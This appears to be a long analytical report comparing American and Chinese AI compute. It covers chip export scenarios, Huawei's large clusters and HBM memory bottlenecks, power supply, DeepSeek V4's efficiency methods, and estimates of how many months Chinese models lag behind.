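McGuire estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The chips would make up about 9% of the computing power he expected Nvidia to produce in 2026. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally and each put its share into a single data centre, each centre would have 750,000 H200s. The largest data centre operating when he wrote, xAI's Colossus, had the equivalent of about 275,000.

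Washington licensed fewer than 900,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and most of them probably never reached mainland China. But McGuire's three million is close to the 3.4 million that companies applied for, so it is a reasonable estimate of how many would get there if both governments stopped objecting.

IFP studied a more powerful chip, the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell design. By the reported specifications, it would have half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 and cost about half as much, so a Chinese laboratory could buy twice as many. IFP estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, mostly because of the extra networking equipment. Limiting the performance of each chip therefore achieves little if the buyer can afford more chips and the seller is allowed to supply them.

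IFP calculated how many times as much new AI compute the United States would acquire as China in 2026, and its figures can also be used to estimate the effect of H200 sales to China. IFP expected American companies to produce 26.1 million H100e that year, three-quarters of them for customers in the United States, and China to produce about 630,000. An H200 counts as one H100e. The table assumes no smuggling and enough spare manufacturing capacity that sales to China don't reduce American purchases.

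| Sales to China in 2026 | New American compute per unit of new Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| 600,000 H200s, the number waiting in Hong Kong | 16 |
| 880,000 H200s, roughly the number of chips licensed | 13 |
| 3 million H200s, McGuire's assumption | 5 |
| B30As, equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned production | 4 |
| B30As, equal to 45% of Nvidia's planned production | 2.4 |

The first 600,000 H200s halve the ratio because China makes so little compute itself. These figures cover only chips acquired in one year, so the lead in total compute would shrink more slowly.

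If factories were already at full capacity, each chip made for China would leave less production for American customers. Under that assumption, IFP puts the two B30A ratios at 3.3 and 1.7. In its most extreme scenario, China buys 45% of the American chip industry's output and gains slightly more compute than the United States. The January rule's conditions on American supply and volume are meant to prevent such outcomes for the H200, and the administration never approved Blackwell sales.

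A defender of limited sales could also point out that a ban wouldn't achieve the ratio of 31 in practice. IFP estimates that smuggling 4% of American production would reduce the ratio to about 12, roughly as much as selling 880,000 H200s legally would. Legal sales at least bring in revenue and let officials see who is buying. But they would replace smuggling only if Chinese buyers could get enough chips legally, and the more powerful Blackwell chips would still be worth smuggling.

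Chinese companies can also buy weaker chips that comply with the export rules. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, twice the number of H20s that ChinaTalk counts. Such cards generally use graphics memory with much lower bandwidth than the H20's high-bandwidth memory, so each would probably run fewer agents than an H20, though three million cards could still run a great many in total.

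## Large clusters of weaker chips and China's electricity supply

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can't match the performance of Nvidia's individual chips. It makes up some of the difference by linking hundreds or thousands of weaker chips into one machine, which uses much more power. Huawei says it aims to meet demand with the manufacturing technology "practically available to the Chinese mainland". China has plenty of electricity for this approach but not enough chips.

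### How fast links help slow chips

The best models are too big for a single chip. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which even at one byte each fill the memory of more than five of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Chips that share a model have to keep exchanging intermediate results and are idle while they wait, so adding chips speeds up the work only if the links between them are fast enough.

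R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only eight of them for each token. If a few chips share the model, each has to hold many experts and keep fetching them from memory. If hundreds of chips share it, each can hold one or two experts and use them for tokens from all the conversations being processed. That saves memory bandwidth but requires much more communication between chips.

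*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Huawei built for such work. The system has 384 Ascend 910 chips in 12 racks, and four more racks that hold only network switches. Every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when they all do so at once. Bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within one.

In a test by Huawei's engineers, each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second running R1, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens in any conversation. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 tokens a second for each Nvidia H800 in its own service. The comparison is tilted in Huawei's favor, because the company ran its own test and gave each conversation only about 4,000 tokens of stored text, far less than an agent accumulates on a long task. Still, the test shows that a well-connected group of Chinese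 chips can run a good model at a competitive speed.

### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's NVL72

Nvidia's equivalent is the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. The figures below come from a comparison of the two systems by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*), as reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

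| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

An Ascend 910C has about a third of a Blackwell's arithmetic speed, but CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips as the comparable Blackwell system. CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much power for each unit of arithmetic speed, but only 1.8 times as much for each unit of memory bandwidth. It is therefore better suited to running models, which depends more on memory bandwidth, than to training them.

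Under the previous section's assumptions about agents that use 40 billion parameters per token, a CloudMatrix could run about 5,200 automated researchers and an NVL72 about 2,600. Each researcher would draw about 106 watts on the Huawei system and 57 watts on Nvidia's.

Huawei's chips also cost more for the same arithmetic performance. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the chips in a CloudMatrix would cost $7.7 million and those in an NVL72 $2.9 million, so Huawei's customers would pay 2.7 times as much for 1.7 times the arithmetic performance.

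A CloudMatrix that ran all year would use about 4,900 megawatt-hours of electricity. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the price Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions in 2025, that would cost about $274,000, less than 4% of the price of the chips. Chinese companies can't legally buy the more efficient NVL72, so for them a CloudMatrix is better than nothing.

### From 384 chips to 8,192

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. According to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026), it fills about 160 cabinets and has a peak speed of 8,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. That equals about 4,000 H100s, or 22 NVL72 racks.

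Huawei couldn't give this many chips the full-speed connections that CloudMatrix has. According to Epoch AI, the design puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group, and connects eight groups. Neighbouring chips have the fastest connections, while data for a distant chip passes through shared links that can become congested. Engineers therefore have to arrange the work to keep the chips that communicate most close together. Huawei hasn't published how fast one half of the system can exchange data with the other, so outsiders can't tell how much performance the design loses.

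Reports differ on how many of each system are in use. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says that Huawei's customers have more than 1,000 systems built on the Ascend 910C. With 384 chips each, they would contain about 300,000 H100e. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) gives the same figure for sales of the Atlas 950. That can't be right for full-size systems, because 1,000 of them would need over eight million chips, more than five times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

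The Ascend 950 is only beginning to reach customers. Huawei scheduled its cloud service on these chips to launch on 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026). The first cluster of 950DTs started up in November and cost about $150 million (ServerNews, *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, 2026). If all that money had been spent on chips at $20,000 each, it would have bought 7,500, equivalent to fewer than 4,000 H100s.

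Huawei's plans are much bigger. According to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), Huawei has brought forward the Ascend 960DT by three quarters to early 2027, and the chip should be about twice as fast as the 950DT. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) describes a planned cluster of almost a million Ascend 960s in 2027. That cluster would need about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei will probably make in 2026.

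### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia is an example of such hardware at scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that in November it had Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI works largely from satellite images, counting cooling equipment to estimate power and looking for moving fans and parked cars to judge whether a building is in use.

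By Epoch AI's estimates, Horinger has about 7% of the compute of xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, which has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts. That implies roughly 1.16 million H100e at Colossus 2, so the power for each H100e is

Horinger: 170,000 kW ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kW

Colossus 2: 946,000 kW ÷ 1,160,000 ≈ 0.8 kW

Both results are calculated from estimates. Horinger's figure also leaves out cooling, so the difference would be larger if Colossus 2's figure includes it. But the specifications of the two systems imply similar results, 1.8 kilowatts per H100e for CloudMatrix and 0.8 for the NVL72.

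Horinger may become less efficient. Epoch AI expects a new building with Ascend 950 chips to add about 37,000 H100 equivalents and 135 megawatts by early 2028, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, is slower at arithmetic than its predecessor, the 910C, because of how Huawei has to make it. The 950DT counts as only half an H100, compared with nearly 0.8 for the 910C.

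### China's advantage in electricity

To match Colossus 2 with Horinger's hardware, Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts. China could supply that easily. In 2024 it generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than twice as much as the United States, and added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 50 in the United States. Most of the Chinese additions were solar panels, which produce nothing at night, so the real difference is smaller. Still, Patel and colleagues calculate that since 2011 China has added as much capacity as the entire American grid.

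American data-centre companies often wait years for a grid connection. Some, including xAI, have installed gas turbines on site to avoid the wait.

Electricity is also cheaper in parts of China than in the United States. Tom's Hardware reports a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some regions, while the average American industrial customer paid a little over $80 in 2024. In late 2025, the press reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. A cut that large would nearly offset the cost of the extra energy CloudMatrix uses per operation.

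Cheaper electricity saves little money, though. If Horinger's equipment ran at full power all year, the electricity would cost about $83 million at $56 per megawatt-hour, or 1.3% of what the site cost to build. Halving the price would save well under 1% of the construction cost each year. China's main advantage is that it can connect a new data centre to the grid quickly.

Chips are harder for China to supply than electricity. A Chinese Colossus 2 would need 2.4 gigawatts of power and 1.16 million H100e, more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

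### Wafer yields and lithography

Chipmakers print many chips on each wafer, a disc of silicon, and discard those with serious defects. The share that works is the yield. A simple formula for it is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of each die, or piece of silicon. If 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work, the same defect rate would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working.

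This probably explains why Huawei used smaller dies in the Ascend 950. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and TSMC made many of them before the US government cut off that supply. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres and depends much more on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many working dies per wafer. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that SMIC's yields were below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

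Export controls on lithography machines add to the problem. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, and SMIC can't close that gap with more electricity.

Even so, SMIC could make far more AI chips than Huawei can finish, because memory is the tighter limit. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, calculate that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce millions of Ascend dies, and they expected it to have advanced capacity for 60,000 a month in 2026.

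### The memory bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Only a few companies can make it well, and the leading ones are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Huawei relied largely on imported stock in 2024 and 2025. The US announced limits on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to China in between, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

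They expected Chinese factories to make only about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than five million. Beijing seems to agree that memory is the bottleneck, because in trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM rather than those on lithography machines.

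Huawei has since found a partial way around the shortage. It sells the Ascend 950 in two versions. The 950PR uses slower memory that China can make in quantity, and is meant for reading prompts. The 950DT uses HBM and is better suited to writing answers. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production for 2026 from the memory available for each type:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from China |
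| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only one chip in six has Chinese-made HBM. Together, the 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

### The forecast for 2028

Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia could make the equivalent of nearly a hundred million.

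The forecast depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that the capacity CXMT devotes to HBM will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of this HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that a smaller manufacturer, XMC, adds another 10%. It also assumes that finished chips appear five months after work on the memory starts.

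Huawei gains less ground from having more memory because Nvidia's chips are improving too. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and it gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte, so the gap in total arithmetic is nearly 200-fold. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory, but it should get about nine times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte, which would still leave a gap of about 100-fold.

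The 1% figure excludes smuggled memory, as well as chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. It also understates Huawei's ability to run automated researchers. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Huawei also hopes to stack processor dies to fit more transistors into the same area. It plans to use stacked dies in AI chips from 2030, while Nvidia is likely to stack more advanced dies in 2028.

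### Could memory output grow faster?

The forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Huawei will make about 1.3 million this year, not counting chips that rely on smuggled memory. But many of the 1.3 million are the weaker 950PR, so the forecast was further off on the number of chips than on their usefulness.

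CXMT could also switch more of its factories to HBM. It was making over 250,000 memory wafers a month in 2025, and Patel and colleagues think China could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half that capacity. CXMT didn't yet have the equipment to convert its production lines, but Patel and colleagues call the conversion "inevitable" and say well-designed sanctions could slow it.

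In an optimistic case modeled by Epoch AI, China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. In another scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories, but its output is still only 11% of Nvidia's. Faster growth in memory supply could therefore make a large difference to Chinese laboratories without bringing Huawei close to Nvidia this decade.

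### Could the United States run out of power first?

At Colossus 2's efficiency, the chips that Nvidia makes in 2026 would need about 19 gigawatts. The chips that Huawei makes that year would need only two or three gigawatts, even though they are less efficient. If American companies can't connect all their chips to the grid, the American lead in usable compute will be smaller than the lead in chips.

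But power shortages are more likely to slow the growth of the American lead than to reverse it. If half of Nvidia's 2026 chips had no electricity, the rest would still have 13 times the computing power of Huawei's. Huawei would draw level only if about 96% of Nvidia's chips sat idle. Nvidia also claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, and companies short of power could switch off their oldest chips first or build data centers abroad.

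### Automated researchers in small clusters

The argument for clusters of weaker chips is strongest for automated research. Copies of a finished model don't have to wait for one another, as the chips in a large training run do, and each copy needs only enough chips to hold it. China could therefore mix old chips with new ones and spread its automated researchers over many CloudMatrix systems in different cities, wherever there is spare power, with little loss from slow links between sites.

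If Horinger had only Ascend 910Cs, it would have about 100,000 of them. Under the previous section's assumptions, those chips could run about 120,000 agents of a model that uses 800 billion parameters per token. That is four times as many agents as Anthropic runs at once on its busiest internal platform. Huawei's customers also want the chips for other work, and Huawei's software is harder to use than Nvidia's. But as with the H20, the number of agents is probably not the main constraint.

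Small experiments can be split among sites just as easily, but training runs for the largest models are harder to split, and the agents would need to test at least some of their ideas at a similar scale. The total compute for small experiments is also limited, since all of Horinger's chips together amount to less than a tenth of the about 870,000 H100e that OpenAI probably used for research at the end of 2025.

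## What Chinese labs have achieved with less compute

Chinese labs have reduced the compute needed to train and run models. DeepSeek has described its methods in the most detail. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro and V4-Flash, use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, keep a compressed record of earlier text, read only part of that record, and store numbers with fewer bits.

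### Using a few experts at a time

Like R1, V4-Pro and V4-Flash are mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a small component called a router scores the experts (blocks of parameters) for every token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. The router also has to spread tokens fairly evenly, because chips that hold rarely chosen experts would otherwise sit idle.

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter used per token. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken 33 times as many operations. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model of the same quality wouldn't need 1.6 trillion parameters.

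V4-Flash, the smaller model, uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. By the same rule, its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter less than Epoch AI estimates for V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reports that the basic version of V4-Flash still beats that of V3.2, an improved V3, on most of the company's internal benchmarks.

### Compressing and skipping old text

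Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it, using the key-value cache. Once an agent has worked through a million tokens of code and logs, rereading the whole cache becomes the largest part of the work.

DeepSeek's V2 model shortened the entry that the cache keeps for each token, as *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) explains. V4 also has fewer entries. In about half of its layers, attention works like this:

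1. The model merges the entries for several neighbouring tokens into one, using weights it learned in training.
2. A small, cheap component called an indexer compares the new token with the merged entries and picks the most relevant ones. This selection is called sparse attention.
3. The model runs the full attention calculation on those entries only, plus the uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens.

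The other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and then read all the merged entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), V4-Flash has 21 layers that pick 512 entries and 20 that keep one entry for every 128 tokens. With a million tokens of earlier text, the full calculation therefore covers 512 merged entries in the first group of layers and about 7,800 in the second, instead of a million tokens.

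For a text that long, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, although V3.2 already used sparse attention. V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. The V4 cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common attention design. The savings are much smaller for short texts, where attention takes a small share of the compute, but automated researchers work on long ones. DeepSeek redesigned the attention layers again in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, to make long-running agents cheaper to run.

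### Smaller numbers and busier chips

An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and it fetches half as much data for each number. But 8-bit arithmetic has larger rounding errors, which can spoil a training run. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic. For V4, it also cut the experts' parameters to four bits and included the rounding in the later stages of training so that the model would adapt to it.

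V4-Pro stores each parameter in half a byte, so it takes up roughly 800 gigabytes instead of 1,600. DeepSeek says the four-bit parameters don't speed up the arithmetic on existing chips, though future chips could gain about a third.

DeepSeek also reduced the time chips spend waiting for one another. It divides the experts into small groups, so that the chips can work on one group while the data for the next is in transit. DeepSeek reports that this makes models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives without the overlap, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. For V4-Pro, computation hides all of the communication if

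operations per second ÷ bytes per second between chips ≤ 6,144

A chip that does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second would need links of about 330 gigabytes a second, and links faster than that wouldn't help with this step. This limit is useful to a laboratory whose chips have slow links.

### The six-million-dollar model

In early 2025, news outlets widely reported that DeepSeek had built a leading model for about $6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3 and covers only the final training run, which took 2.79 million H800-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. It stated in the report that this excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

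The reported cost of the final training run is plausible. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the reported chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a realistic speed for an H800. But if final runs take about a tenth of a lab's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the compute behind V3 would have cost around $56 million at the same price per chip-hour. That figure is a better guide to what a competitor starting from nothing would have had to spend, though it still excludes staff.

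### What the same compute buys

Epoch AI also scores models on its capabilities index, so its data allow a rough comparison of results with training compute.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
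| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute if the estimate of GPT-5's compute is right.

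Some of that saving comes from releasing the model later. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a model released six months later needs 1.7 times less. That leaves a six- or sevenfold difference in compute between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 unaccounted for. Better Chinese methods could explain it, but so could distillation, errors in the estimates, or benchmarks that overstate the abilities of Chinese models.

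OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and scored five points lower, which suggests that Alibaba's methods were at least competitive. But gpt-oss-120b is smaller, and OpenAI wasn't trying to build its best model.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period. Several other measurements cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese.

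The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Epoch AI reports results from its own cyber index in *Open-weight models*. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated V4-Pro on nine benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb 2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Models behind | Lag in months |
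|---|---|---|
| Epoch capabilities index, since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch capabilities index, January–May 2026 | Best open models | 4, or 6 on a stricter definition |
| AISI hacking tasks, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI benchmarks, April 2026 | V4-Pro | About 8 |
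| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |

The lowest figures for the lag depend partly on the definition of catching up. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open model as level with an older American one unless the American model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in score was eight points, and Epoch AI says the best models gain about 14 points a year, so the lag by that measure would be nearly seven months.

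Matching an older model is also a poor measure of how far a lab is behind the newest one. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored as well as GPT-5.4, which was then 3.4 months old, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of both.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. On the tests in DeepSeek's own paper, V4-Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that weren't public, found that V4-Pro performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4-Pro was within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4-Pro's odds of solving a given task.

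The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap, while CAISI shows a widening one. The private tests are still a good reason to take CAISI's figure seriously, since a separate comparison, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. DeepSeek has also given different estimates of its own lag, three to six months on reasoning benchmarks in the V4 paper and 12 to 18 months overall in the leaked investor minutes.

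Small percentage differences can also be misleading. On Epoch AI's index, eight points are only about 5% of the leading score but represent around seven months of progress. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes a Stanford report's claim that the gap "has effectively closed", which is based partly on the 2.7% lead that Anthropic's best model held in March.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how quickly other models can overtake a strong one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public American models in a test of front-end coding. It also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

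K3 was also much weaker at hacking than at coding. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, K3 failed to run code of its choosing on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models succeeded in about 20.

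More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. These scores aren't comparable with those from June because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods. The article suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

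### Models that outsiders can't test

All these comparisons leave out most unreleased models. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because American companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons.

The time a company spends using a model internally before releasing it matters more for automated research than for sales. If the public lag is seven months and an American company uses its best model internally for three months before release, a Chinese laboratory that uses its own models only once they are public has research tools that are ten months behind. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and using them would shorten that lag. METR's study of Anthropic, which included unreleased models, suggests that the difference between internal and public models can be large.

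### Converting a compute gap into months

Suppose that the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows 15-fold a year. If China has a fifth as much effective compute as the United States,

lag in years = log(5) ÷ log(15) = 0.59

or about seven months. Now suppose that automation makes algorithms improve twice as fast in both countries. Two threefold improvements a year make a ninefold one, so effective compute grows 45-fold.

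| Algorithms improve each year by | Effective compute grows each year by | Lag with a fivefold gap | Lag with a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 7.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 9 times | 45 times | 5.1 months | 7.3 months |
| 27 times | 135 times | 3.9 months | 5.6 months |

The United States has five or ten times as much effective compute as China in every row of the table. China seems to be catching up only because each month now brings more progress, which shortens the lag.

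The same effect can hide a growing lead. If American algorithms start improving ninefold a year and Chinese algorithms don't speed up, the fivefold gap becomes 15-fold after a year, while the lag grows only from 7.1 to 8.5 months. If both countries doubled their pace of algorithmic progress and the lag stayed at seven months, the gap would grow to nearly tenfold. A stable lag is therefore weak evidence that automation isn't helping the United States pull ahead.

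IFP's estimate also looks less odd under this formula, because raising the American compute advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold adds about ten months to the lead at the slowest pace in the table and less than six months at the fastest.

### Automation inside Chinese laboratories

MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code, according to Qian. Anthropic reports a similar share, but the figures may not be comparable, since companies can count code before or after review. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research.

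The Shanghai Innovation Institute found over 100 neural-network designs in two days with a system that, it says, also records how AI agents use tools in real tasks and feeds those records back into training. The institute calls this a "self-evolving closed loop". But designs are easy to produce in large numbers, and two days is too short to test which of them still beat existing designs in a large training run.

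Both claims come from the organisations themselves. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but no outside group is known to have done the same at a Chinese company. Outside tests of Chinese AI cover finished models rather than the research that produced them.

Those tests do give some idea of how good a Chinese automated researcher would be. DeepSeek says V4-Pro was better at agent work than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its internal tests and close to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five months before V4. CAISI's software-translation test is a better guide because DeepSeek couldn't have trained on it. V4-Pro scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5 on that test. A lab relying on V4-Pro could therefore run many agents cheaply but would probably have to correct their work more often.

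### Whether published methods help the richer side

American companies can use published Chinese methods on far more chips than Chinese labs have, and DeepSeek makes this easy. The open-source version of its communication software is for Nvidia chips, and Nvidia provided instructions for running V4 on its chips the day the model was released. The coding company Cursor has built its own model on a Chinese one, according to The Decoder.

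American companies may gain more from the smaller cache than Chinese labs do. The earlier estimate of agents per chip assumed that writing each token requires five gigabytes of parameters and five of cache. If the cache shrinks to half a gigabyte and nothing else changes, 100,000 H20s can run 1.24 million agents instead of 970,000, a 28% increase. The same number of H100s can run about 2.4 million instead of 1.5 million, a 66% increase. The H20 gains less because it has plenty of memory bandwidth and spends much of its time on arithmetic.

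Newer American hardware, which Chinese companies can't legally buy, may widen the difference. Nvidia claims that a GB200 NVL72 rack runs V4-Pro with 30 times the performance per watt of the H200 at similar response speeds. Nvidia sells both products and chose the conditions for the comparison, so the typical advantage is probably smaller.

Some methods favour the side with worse hardware. DeepSeek overlaps communication with computation, which makes very fast links less valuable and so weakens one of Nvidia's advantages over Huawei. Saving memory bandwidth should also help chips with slow memory more, such as Huawei's Ascend 950PR. The difference is small in the agent example, however, where a chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and a third of its bandwidth would run 76% more agents, compared with 66% more for the H100.

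American companies can add published Chinese methods to their own secret ones, while Chinese laboratories have to rediscover those secrets or wait for them to leak. Published efficiency gains are therefore more likely to preserve or widen the gap in effective compute than to close it. The leading American companies don't disclose enough about their models to show how much DeepSeek's work has helped them.

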